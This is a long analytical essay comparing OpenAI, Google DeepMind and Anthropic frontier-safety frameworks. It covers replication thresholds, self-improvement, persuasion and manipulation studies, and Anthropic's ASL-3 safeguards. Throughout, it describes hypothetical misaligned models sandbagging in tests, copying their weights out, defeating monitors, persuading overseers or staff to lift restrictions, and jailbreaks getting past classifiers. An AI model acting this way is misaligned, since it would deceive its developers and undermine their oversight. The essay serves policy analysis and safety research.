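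The measures for self-improvement aren't very good either. Mowshowitz points out that if each generation takes four weeks, three months of sustained progress would produce three new generations before OpenAI could confirm that the threshold had been crossed. OpenAI calls this measure a lagging indicator and also relies on the arrival of a superhuman research agent, which is hard to test for directly. Its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, use narrower tests. The one for GPT-5.4 Thinking, for example, lists MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks. These tests are proxies for self-improvement, just as a test of buying computing power is a proxy for replication.

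OpenAI's stated reason was the maturity of the threat model, which isn't one of its five criteria. The criteria require only a causal pathway and a plausible threat model. The distinction can still reasonably be defended, because a threat model can be clear about how control fails and vague about what happens next. For self-improvement, OpenAI can explain each step without knowing what the new risks will be: models do more of the research, new capabilities appear faster, and existing oversight misses the risks they bring.

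The difficult step for replication may be getting from many copies of a model to thousands of deaths. OpenAI's definition says the model must do this without using capabilities from the Tracked Categories. If that excludes hacking and biological weapons, OpenAI has to explain how a model could cause a catastrophe through fraud and other ordinary crimes, which it understandably found hard. Mowshowitz first read the definition this way, but says he has since been assured that OpenAI didn't mean this. If replicating models may also hack, the gap in the threat model is much smaller.

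The criteria therefore explain only part of the difference. OpenAI tracks self-improvement largely because it could produce dangers faster than people can name them. This is already an argument from unknown unknowns, and a similar one applies to replication. If people can't shut a model down, they can't correct what it does, including things that no threat model described.

### What a Research Category triggers

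OpenAI promises to develop the threat models for every Research Category, improve the tests, and share summaries of its findings where feasible. Its advisory group periodically reviews the results and can recommend changes to the framework. OpenAI also lists a "potential response" for each category.

| Research Category | Potential response | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Require a misalignment safeguards report | The model is "High" or "Critical" in a Tracked Category |
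| Sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in tests) | Use a test method that overcomes it, or a conservative upper bound on the model's true result | None stated |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Convert it to a Tracked Category | None stated |
| Undermining safeguards | Require the case for the safeguards to hold up against this ability or tendency | The model is "High" or "Critical" in a Tracked Category |
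| Nuclear and radiological | Heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government | None stated |

Some of these responses would make a practical difference. A misalignment safeguards report has to explain how a model acting against its developers' intentions could cause severe harm, and what would prevent it. A conservative upper bound could put a model over a threshold that its test score didn't reach. For example, if the threshold is 75% and a model that may be sandbagging scores 65%, allowing 15 points for hidden ability gives an upper bound of 80%, so OpenAI should treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

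OpenAI doesn't say how large such an allowance should be. Zach Stein-Perlman, another critic of AI companies' safety policies, thinks OpenAI should add a safety buffer to all of its tests, and not only to allow for sandbagging. OpenAI regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may find better ways to draw out its abilities, but Stein-Perlman argues that the tests are meant to find an upper bound.

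The response for replication is much weaker. Suppose a model passes every replication test but stays below "High" in biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement. Under the 2023 framework, it would have been rated "critical", and OpenAI would have stopped developing it until mitigations brought the risk down. Under the 2025 framework, the listed response is to make replication a Tracked Category, which would require OpenAI to write a threat model and agree on thresholds. OpenAI's advisory group has a fast track for urgent risks, and its leadership can delay a release for any reason, but the framework doesn't require OpenAI to hold the model back in the meantime.

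This may not happen often in practice. A model that can replicate is probably also good at hacking, and recent models have already crossed other thresholds. OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" in cybersecurity and biology, but none as "High" in self-improvement, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026). A "High" cyber rating requires strong security around the weights, safeguards against misuse, and safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale. These measures should make it harder for a model to copy itself out of the company, even though OpenAI chose them for another threat.

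Being a Tracked Category doesn't guarantee much protection either. At the "High" level, self-improvement requires only security controls, which could stop somebody stealing the model but would do little about research moving too fast inside OpenAI. The company says that by the time it reaches "High", it will need to have made significant progress on safety research and operations to be ready for "Critical". Stein-Perlman and Mowshowitz both noticed that cybersecurity is the only Tracked Category whose table entry calls for safeguards against misalignment. So "High" self-improvement by itself would not lead to a misalignment report, although long-range autonomy, which OpenAI doesn't track, could.

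Mowshowitz is particularly unhappy with OpenAI's response to undermining safeguards. He thinks that if a highly capable model is actively sabotaging its safeguards, OpenAI should not consider releasing it at all, and that adding stronger safeguards is the wrong lesson. This seems right when the model has shown a tendency to sabotage, but it is less obvious when testers have found only the ability, since the model might never attempt it.

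### Choosing safeguards for known pathways

OpenAI asks for plausible pathways again in section 4.1 of the framework, when it selects safeguards for a model that has crossed a threshold. An appendix narrows the requirement to known pathways. OpenAI can show that it has sufficiently reduced a risk by addressing "all plausible known vectors" of severe harm, so an unknown pathway can't count against the safeguards.

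For misuse by people, OpenAI can argue that users can't get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy users have access. For a misaligned model, it can argue that the model can't act autonomously, has good values, reliably follows instructions, operates under effective oversight, or lacks the access it would need to cause harm. For each known pathway to harm, one of these arguments may be enough.

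This improves on the 2023 method, in which OpenAI planned to rerun its dangerous-capability tests after adding safeguards and see whether the scores fell. OpenAI now calls that approach flawed. Stein-Perlman explains that a model with safeguards will usually refuse a direct dangerous request, so it scores low on the test. The low score is weak evidence of how the model would respond to an attacker using a jailbreak, a technique for getting around the safeguards.

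Choosing safeguards threat by threat leaves gaps, and the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, gives some evidence of how large they can be. The institute found jailbreaks that worked across a range of malicious requests for every system it tested. Companies had made progress in biology, where expert testers needed 10 minutes to break one system's safeguards but more than seven hours to break those of another system released six months later.

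Safeguards in other areas had improved much less. The institute found that experts could break the same model's safeguards far more quickly for harmful requests outside biology. One reason is that developers sometimes build monitors for only one kind of request. These results show that concentrating on a named threat works, since breaking the later system took about 40 times as much effort, but that the benefit doesn't automatically spread to threats the designers didn't have in mind.

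Some of OpenAI's options are less specific. A model without internet access can't use the internet for any harmful plan, whether or not anyone anticipated it. OpenAI also suggests testing its oversight by training an agent to be as adversarial as possible and checking whether monitors catch it. The testers don't need to decide in advance how the agent will misbehave, so this could reveal a pathway that was missing from the list. Both options are good reasons to think the procedure is better than the word "known" implies, but OpenAI presents them as examples and doesn't commit to using either for any particular model.

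### Defending against a more capable opponent

In May 2025, Mowshowitz objected to the whole procedure. He thinks OpenAI assumes that people can list the risks, consider them one at a time, and match each to a safeguard. If nobody can think of a way for something to go wrong, the model passes. He argues that this can't work against an opponent that is smarter or knows more than the defenders, because it can find a route they didn't consider. There are also far too many possible actions in the real world for anyone to check them all.

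A club chess player can be almost certain of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which move will decide the game. The club player's inability to foresee the winning attack is part of why the grandmaster will win, so it would be a mistake to require a description of the attack before taking the danger seriously. If a model's abilities exceed those of its developers in the same way, the lack of a detailed threat model is very weak evidence that the model is safe.

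The objection depends on there being an opponent who can study the defences and exploit whatever is missing. A misaligned model might do this, and so might a human attacker, although defenders have a better chance of anticipating someone with roughly their own abilities. The objection therefore applies most strongly to autonomy and replication, where the model itself may be causing the harm. It is much less convincing for biological misuse by novices, because experts understand most of the steps better than the attackers do.

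Mowshowitz accepts that it also depends on how capable the model is. OpenAI could reply that its "Critical" thresholds cover the more dangerous models and that it has promised to halt development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Mowshowitz argues that the halt needs to come before a model reaches the threshold, because a superhuman model might already be able to defeat the tests and controls meant to stop it.

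An opponent that can find routes nobody imagined may also find a way around a broad safeguard, so the objection applies to the alternatives to OpenAI's approach as well. Cutting off a model's internet access removes many routes, but a sufficiently capable model might persuade an employee to restore it. Taken to its limit, the objection is a reason not to build or run such a model until people understand it better. Broad safeguards are still useful against models that are only somewhat more capable than their developers in a few areas, because they obstruct many routes without anyone having to predict them.

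Mowshowitz proposes that OpenAI start from its 2023 wording on replication, under which a model is "Critical" if it can profitably survive and replicate with minimal human instruction. A model would be "High" if it could do the same when people told it explicitly how. OpenAI could apply both levels by judgement until it had better tests. However, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, his mostly favourable review of the 2023 version, he thought that the "critical" levels and the "high" level for autonomy seemed too high.

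### Did the search for unknown unknowns matter?

Stein-Perlman was glad that OpenAI had dropped the "unknown unknowns" category. He thought it had never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it in practice. But he considers the company untrustworthy on safety, and he thought the new framework was too vague to be much of a commitment.

OpenAI made some effort to find risks it had not yet identified. *Frontier risk and preparedness* describes a public competition that was part of the company's work on unknown unknowns. OpenAI asked for unusual but plausible ways to misuse its models to cause a catastrophe, and offered each of the ten best entries $25,000 in credits for using its models. Hundreds of people entered. Winning proposals included setting off a financial crisis in a strategically important country, causing plane crashes by accessing radio frequencies, and interfering with patients'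 medical doses. OpenAI said that the exercise helped it find new types of risk and would improve its testing.

It is harder to show that the search changed what OpenAI guarded against. Roughly 70% of entrants in the public competition emphasised persuasion, which was already on the list. All three Tracked Categories in the 2025 framework come from the 2023 categories. Sandbagging and undermining safeguards did become separate Research Categories, but OpenAI doesn't say whether its search led to them. One public competition is also little output for a process meant to run continually, although the team's internal monthly reports might contain more.

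Stein-Perlman doesn't explain why the category of unknown unknowns never made sense, but the obvious problem is that nobody can write a test for a danger they can't describe, so the category could never have a meaningful threshold. That is a correct criticism of a category, but OpenAI had set up a search, and it makes sense to search for dangers that may be missing from a list. A search is also less burdensome than most safeguards, because it places no constraints on a model until it finds something.

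Under the 2023 framework, the Preparedness team had to identify a new risk, gather evidence and persuade OpenAI's leadership before the framework changed. Mowshowitz therefore gives it too much credit when he describes it as treating unknown unknowns as a threat without requiring anyone to identify them first. The 2025 version also lets OpenAI add new categories, either in a periodic review or when it learns something significant. The main loss is that the framework no longer assigns a particular team to look for them.

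The change to model autonomy was more important. The 2023 threshold for replication could have stopped the development of a model even if nobody had described the harms it would eventually cause. The search for unknown unknowns could not have done that by itself. Stein-Perlman's criticism doesn't apply to the replication threshold, because replication is a known capability that can be tested, even though its consequences are uncertain.

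### How close models are to replicating

The AI Security Institute has done so with RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations of the skills a model would need to replicate autonomously. They cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto new computers, and staying there. In some tasks, a model has to pass financial services' identity checks or buy computing power from a cloud provider.

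On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) dates the published results to December 2025, so the models they describe are now more than a year old.

Mowshowitz had cited RepliBench in May 2025 as showing that autonomous replication was close. The AI Security Institute, however, judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, because the benchmark's tasks were simplified versions of the real ones. Models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new computers and keep their access once there. A real attempt would also require them to complete all the stages in order without anyone noticing.

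A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the sequence matters. If replication takes four independent steps and a model succeeds at each 60% of the time, its chance of completing all four is about 13%:

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13

If success at each step rises to 90%, the overall chance rises to about 66%. So a model that gets one and a half times better at the individual steps becomes five times as likely to succeed overall. Real steps aren't independent, and some are harder than others. A model might also get several tries, or a single failure might expose it. But models could go from unlikely to replicate to likely to replicate within a few releases, and OpenAI took 16 months to replace the first version of its framework with the second.

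These results support OpenAI's view that replication was not an urgent danger in April 2025. They give less support to the claim that it wasn't ready for tracking, because the institute compared models released over more than two years and found a clear upward trend. OpenAI could fairly object that RepliBench measures skills rather than how much harm a replicating model would cause, so it doesn't "closely track" severe harm as the criterion requires. But a test of machine-learning engineering doesn't measure how much harm faster AI research would cause either.

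Any of these scores could be too low if the model was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. The institute confirmed that models can hide their abilities when testers tell them to, and found that its detection methods were less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task. It also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that models were sandbagging without being told to. It found no model reasoning openly about underperforming, but the search could have missed a model that hid its intentions.

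Tracking replication in 2025 would probably have required little of OpenAI beyond regular tests, since the best available evidence suggests that no model would have crossed a sensible threshold. Choosing that threshold is the difficult part. A threshold of 60% on simplified tasks would have restricted models that probably couldn't replicate in reality, while waiting until a model had replicated in the wild would leave no time to prepare. Mowshowitz's "High" level partly avoids both problems, because it covers models that can replicate only with detailed instructions, so the developer gets some warning before a model can replicate without them.

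## OpenAI dropped persuasion and Google DeepMind added manipulation

OpenAI made autonomous replication a Research Category, but in April 2025 it removed persuasion, one of its four Tracked Risk Categories in 2023, from the framework altogether. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation, a closely related ability. Both companies start from a path to severe harm, so they agree on asking for a threat model, but they disagree about which harms are severe enough to count and what to do when a harm would arrive slowly.

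### What OpenAI used to guard against

Strong persuasion is normally rare because it takes a lot of human effort, as in a long one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast. OpenAI reasoned in 2023 that a model could make all content up to its own level of persuasiveness almost free to produce, so it set its thresholds by the kind of human persuasion a model could match.

| Level | The model is about as persuasive as | What worried OpenAI |
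|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Very little, since such articles are already common |
| Medium | A typical opinion piece, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Biased journalism, political campaigning, ordinary scams |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
| Critical | Something that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Control of nation states, extraction of secrets, interference with democracy |

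The category also included tests for deception and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up information or access.

The lower levels were reasonably easy to test. OpenAI rated o1 "medium" because the model's arguments were about as persuasive as human-written ones on the same topics but no better than those of top human writers. The "high" level was much vaguer. OpenAI didn't say who counts as a country-wide change agent, and it is hard to see how anyone would run an experiment to compare a model with one.

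### Which criterion excluded it

In the 2025 framework, OpenAI says persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It cites only one of its five criteria, severity, which requires a threat model ending in mass casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

OpenAI had already outlined some ways persuasion could lead to disaster in 2023. But even a detailed plan for swinging a national vote could fail its severity test, because OpenAI counts harm in deaths and financial loss, and a stolen election doesn't come with a figure for either. So a missing threat model explains the exclusion only in part. Existing accounts traced persuasion to outcomes that most people would consider very bad, but not all the way to mass death or enormous financial loss.

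OpenAI's definition of severe harm had hardly changed when the company dropped persuasion. In 2023 OpenAI defined catastrophic risk as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe harm or death for "many individuals", but it still tracked persuasion. It seems to have later started applying a similar definition more strictly.

OpenAI also argues that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It mentions its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, a group concerned with recording where digital content came from, and its support for state laws on the same subject. But that argument is about who should respond, which is not one of the five criteria. OpenAI still tracks biology and cybersecurity, which also need help from society, and it promises to contribute to pandemic preparedness and cyberdefence policy.

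A better reason for excluding persuasion might have been that it fails the criterion that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, since a society that can respond can perhaps repair the damage. OpenAI doesn't make that argument explicitly.

OpenAI created Research Categories for capabilities that don't meet the criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm, so failing the criteria doesn't explain why persuasion didn't become one. To leave it out, OpenAI had to believe either that persuasion couldn't contribute to severe harm or that other parts of the company would handle it better.

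### Where OpenAI handles persuasion now

Outside the framework, OpenAI relies on its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would monitor how people use its models after release for signs of violations.

There is some evidence that a company can restrain its models this way. FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested whether models would try to persuade people on harmful topics. In August 2025 even the most cautious model tried in about a quarter of cases. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that in a later round GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried on topics that everyone agrees are harmful, while Google's Gemini had become worse. So OpenAI improved on this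 measure despite having dropped the category, while Google, which had just added one, did not. However, the tests measured models' willingness to persuade, and a threshold is meant to respond to their ability.

By dropping persuasion, OpenAI mainly lost a limit that depended on how persuasive a model is. Under the 2023 rules, a persuasive enough model could not have been released. OpenAI's ban on campaigning stays the same whether a model is as persuasive as an average columnist or far better than any human. Because the ban applies to customers, it also does little about a model that persuades people in pursuit of its own aims.

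Parts of the old category survive in two Research Categories. Long-range autonomy includes successful social engineering, and undermining safeguards includes deception. Persuasion could return in the rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributes the rewrite to a model that came close to a critical threshold in cybersecurity.

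### How Google DeepMind derives a level

The main thresholds in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are its Critical Capability Levels. To set one, the company looks for domains in which severe harm seems most likely and identifies the foreseeable paths to that harm. It defines the level as the minimum abilities a model would need to follow those paths.

Suppose fraudsters use a model to talk large numbers of people into a worthless investment. The model must be able to hold a conversation, change what people believe about the investment, and get them to hand over money. It must do this reliably, because fooling a few unusually trusting people wouldn't cause severe harm. It doesn't need to write malware or know any biology, so the level doesn't include those abilities.

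Google DeepMind tests for the level with "early warning evaluations", and sets an alert threshold slightly below it in case a model crosses the level between assessments. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company examines it more closely and prepares a response plan. If the model reaches the level itself, the company can release it externally only after judging the remaining risk acceptable based on a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are good enough.

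Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, two months after the EU's Code of Practice listed it. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) says the addition builds on the company's own research into how generative AI manipulates people. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the company had developed a new suite of tests for harmful manipulation.

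A model reaches the level if its conversations with people can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings that the company has identified. This must also be reasonably likely to cause additional harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The framework doesn't quantify "severe", so it could cover harms that OpenAI's definition excludes.

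This is still a named-threat requirement, but a fairly loose one, because the level specifies no attacker or victim. Google DeepMind labels the level "exploratory" and warns that it may change substantially because the research is at an early stage. OpenAI treated an immature threat model as a reason not to set a threshold for autonomous replication, whereas Google DeepMind set a provisional threshold for manipulation while it kept working on the threat model.

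The April 2026 revision, version 3.1, kept the level almost word for word but recommended stronger security for the model's weights, enough to stop insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google DeepMind decided against anything more expensive because manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself. Much the same considerations could have justified OpenAI's exclusion of persuasion, but Google DeepMind used them to decide how strong the safeguards should be. That seems better, because slow harm can still be large.

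Version 3.1 also introduced lower thresholds for harms that are significant but not severe. These thresholds cover weapons of mass destruction and misalignment, but not yet manipulation.

### How to test for manipulation

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion. A model that gives someone accurate facts for a medical decision is persuading them, but it is manipulating them if it frightens them into a choice that damages their health. OpenAI's old persuasion category covered both, so Google DeepMind's manipulation category is narrower.

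King describes nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers recorded each person's attitude, then randomly assigned them to material without AI, a model told to manipulate them, or a model that steered them without being told to manipulate. Afterwards they measured attitudes again and asked participants to make a decision. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) lists the subjects as public policy, finance and health, and says that some decisions carried real stakes.

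The researchers measured whether the model changed people's minds (efficacy) and how often it tried manipulative tactics (propensity). Models used these tactics most often when explicitly told to. They were least effective on health, and success on one subject did not predict success on another.

This is good evidence for naming the contexts first. A single score for "manipulation" would average over subjects on which a model behaves very differently, and could hide the one on which it is dangerous. For the same reason, a reassuring result in finance is weak evidence about a subject that nobody has tested. The level applies only in "identified" contexts, so its usefulness depends heavily on which contexts are listed.

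No laboratory study can settle the last part of the definition, about severe harm, because researchers can't ethically manipulate a whole country. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers manipulation, but researchers still have to use tests on volunteers as a proxy for harm on a much larger scale.

### AI against expert persuaders

The best evidence on AI's raw ability to persuade comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Several of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute.

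In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on British policy. They then had a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the position again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The researchers instructed the AI persuaders, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, to persuade by providing information.

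All the human persuaders except the random recruits competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they helped choose the topics.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random recruits | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
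| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. Even then, no individual persuader had an estimated effect above the AI's average. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

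The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from speed and volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human reply length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

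That last result makes King's distinction harder to apply, because a model can mislead people without frightening or flattering them. The AI was supposed to inform people, which sounds like rational persuasion, but false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants were nearly unable to tell when their partner's claims were inaccurate.

The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

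Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. The researchers hadn't preregistered this follow-up, but it is unusually long for a study of this kind.

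### From a conversation to severe harm

These results make OpenAI's rating of o1 look out of date. In text, models now beat some of the best debaters in the world, rather than just matching ordinary writers. It is unclear whether this would have counted as "high" in 2023, because nobody has measured how persuasive a country-wide change agent is. It falls far short of "critical", because giving away a few pence of an unexpected bonus is hardly acting against one's natural interest, and about half of the initial opponents still didn't support the position after talking to the AI.

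The study is also a limited guide to politics. The participants were paid volunteers who agreed to a long conversation with a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that persuaders people already know and trust might do better, and that speech or face-to-face contact might change the result.

The larger gap is reach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 10 million voters and that a conversation with an AI changes 2% of the votes of those who have one. A campaign that gets 1% of voters to talk to its chatbot changes 2,000 votes:

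10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2,000

Suppose a model changes the votes of 2% of the people it reaches. If it reaches 100,000 people in an electorate of 10 million, it changes 2,000 votes. Doubling its persuasiveness would raise that to 4,000, while reaching half the electorate at the original 2% would raise it to 100,000. A capability test measures only the 2%, so it can't show whether a model will swing an election.

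AI developers already have the kind of reach that outside campaigns may struggle to get. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, and that a developer could influence public debates by deciding which positions its models will argue for. OpenAI's ban on political campaigning by customers wouldn't address this. A threat model that started with the developer, or with a misaligned model that many people consult, would be quite different from one about propaganda by outsiders.

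### Could people undo the damage?

The most serious argument for keeping persuasion in a framework is that its victims may not want help. After a cyberattack, people know something is wrong and try to fix it, but someone persuaded by a model thinks they have learned something and may defend the model against anyone who tries to restrict it. OpenAI's criterion is whether feasible measures exist to repair a harm, but a feasible repair may not happen if the people in charge no longer see a problem.

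This is especially worrying inside an AI company. A persuasive enough model could convince the staff who test it that it is safe and that its persuasiveness is nothing to worry about. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a similar concern about misaligned systems influencing their auditors.

The reply is that a real campaign to change public opinion across a country is slow, visible and open to correction. Opponents can answer it, journalists can investigate it, and companies can close the accounts behind it. The follow-up partly supports this, since about 85% of the AI's effect had faded within months without anyone trying to reverse it.

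I think this reply is right about a single conversation but claims too much beyond that.

People may talk to the same chatbot every day, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations sustain the effect. Private chats are also much less visible than advertisements. Labels may not help much, because telling people that AI wrote a message did not make it less persuasive in earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues.

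Some decisions also stay in effect after the beliefs behind them fade. If a vote takes place the day after the conversation, the 12.9-point shift matters more than the 1.9 points that remain months later. The initial shift also matters more for a decision to release a model's weights, because nobody can reverse the release once the persuasion wears off.

So the evidence favours the reply for ordinary political argument spread over months, but supports it much less when a few people make a quick and permanent decision. No experiment has shown that a model can reliably persuade its overseers not to restrict it. But in 2025 OpenAI kept "Critical" levels for biology and cybersecurity while stating that none of its models had reached them, and it could easily have done the same for persuasion.

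Google DeepMind's level doesn't fully cover this danger either, because it deals with people misusing a model to manipulate others. A separate threshold applies when a model understands its situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out the model seriously undermining human control. That could include a model that persuades its overseers, but the definition doesn't mention persuasion. The manipulation studies also tested members of the public rather than the staff who decide whether to release a model.

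## Anthropic applied safeguards before or without a formal threshold

Google DeepMind gave manipulation a provisional threshold while it was still working on the threat model. Anthropic had done something similar in 2023, when it set a threshold for autonomous replication in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It wanted a threshold in place while it developed a better sense of the potential threats. It withdrew the threshold in October 2024 because it no longer thought replication at that level called for stronger safeguards.

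Anthropic has since made three decisions that didn't depend on showing that a model had crossed a threshold. In May 2025 it strengthened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 without knowing whether the model had crossed one. In April 2026 it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its cyber abilities, which the policy had no threshold for. In June 2026 it said Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

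### The policy in 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) groups safeguards into AI Safety Level Standards, or ASLs. Every Anthropic model had to meet at least ASL-2, which includes training models to refuse harmful requests and having enough security to stop most opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 adds defences against persistent misuse attempts and against theft of model weights by criminal groups and most other non-state attackers.

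Anthropic set thresholds in only two domains. The first was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached the lower threshold, CBRN-3, if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or deploy such weapons, compared with what they could have done using 2023's online resources. The second was automated AI research, which Anthropic included partly because, like OpenAI, it was concerned that new risks might emerge faster than its tests could detect them.

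Anthropic didn't need a threat model to decide when to run a full assessment. It ran one after at least a fourfold increase in a model's "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. Six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities would also be enough. This was close to a general capability trigger, but only for testing. The named threats still determined what the testers looked for and which safeguards followed.

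For each threshold, Anthropic had to make a compelling case that it had mapped the most likely and consequential threat models, and argue that no threat model it wasn't evaluating posed substantial risk. This was an unusually direct demand to think about Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row. But it applied to one threshold at a time, so it couldn't produce safeguards for a capability that had no threshold, such as persuasion. Anthropic recognised the risk from persuasion in a footnote but said it didn't yet understand persuasion well enough to include it.

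### Opus 4 and the burden of proof

Version 2.2 required Anthropic to show that a model was far enough below each threshold. If it couldn't, it had to act as though the model had crossed that threshold. According to a footnote, Anthropic might have to do this for a substantial period with models that weren't demonstrably close to a threshold but that it couldn't show were far enough below it.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why a developer might want such a rule. Suppose that applying ASL-3 unnecessarily costs 1 and failing to apply it when it is needed costs 19. If p is the probability that the model is over the threshold, upgrading has an expected cost of 1 − p and not upgrading has an expected cost of 19p. The two are equal when

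1 − p = 19p, so p = 0.05

The developer should therefore upgrade once the probability passes 5%, even though the model is very likely still below the threshold. A rule that required proof of danger would not trigger an upgrade at that point.

After Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed some improvement in biological weapons tests, Anthropic decided to put stronger protections on its next frontier model even if it hadn't established that they were necessary, according to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It wanted the protections ready before they were required, and it expected to need practice running them.

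Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some weapons-related tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses. It also behaved more worryingly in sessions with expert testers, some of whom said it was qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 says the company had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold but could not clearly rule it out. Anthropic released the model under ASL-3 as a "precautionary, provisional action".

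Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time and kept it at ASL-2, because its improvements were more modest. It also ruled out the need for ASL-4 on Opus 4. So the rule still allowed a new model to stay at a lower level if the evidence was good enough.

Meta's revised framework also puts the burden of proof on the claim that a model is safe, but under both policies someone must first name the threat and set a threshold. Otherwise there is no p to estimate and nothing for the developer to rule out. If Opus 4 had been equally capable in some area outside the two domains, the same uncertainty would not have required Anthropic to do anything.

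### What ASL-3 protected against

The safeguards also followed the named threat closely. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes the new deployment measures as narrowly focused on weapons, particularly on long, end-to-end help with making them. Anthropic's experts thought most of the danger lay in long processes that require repeated interactions. The company therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which reliably get past a model's defences, and didn't set out to block single facts that anyone can look up.

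The main new defence was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that monitor users' questions and Opus 4's answers and block dangerous material as it appears. To train them, Anthropic divided uses of the model into those that were prohibited, those that were clearly permissible, and those that might be acceptable but were relevant to the threat, then generated artificial examples of each. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

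The test results fit this narrow design. On simple harmful requests about many subjects, Opus 4 responded harmlessly 98.43% of the time without the new safeguards and 98.76% with them. The safeguards blocked every harmful response when Anthropic reran the biology requests with them on. The overall rate barely changed because the tests also covered subjects such as cyberattacks, influence operations and violent speech, which the classifiers weren't designed for.

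The security half of ASL-3 was more general. Anthropic used more than 100 controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights and a limit on how fast data can leave its secure systems. Copying one terabyte of weights would take about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second and nearly 12 days at 1 megabyte a second, which gives Anthropic time to notice a theft. A threat model still set the limits of this protection. Version 2.2 excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, on the grounds that a model needing only ASL-3 would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm.

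Outsiders can't fully check this reasoning because Anthropic withheld the details of its weapons threat models to avoid encouraging misuse. The precaution is sensible, but critics have less to dispute than they do with Meta's published scenarios.

### When ruling out becomes a matter of opinion

The same rule was harder to apply to AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower research threshold, which is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. But it acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming more difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

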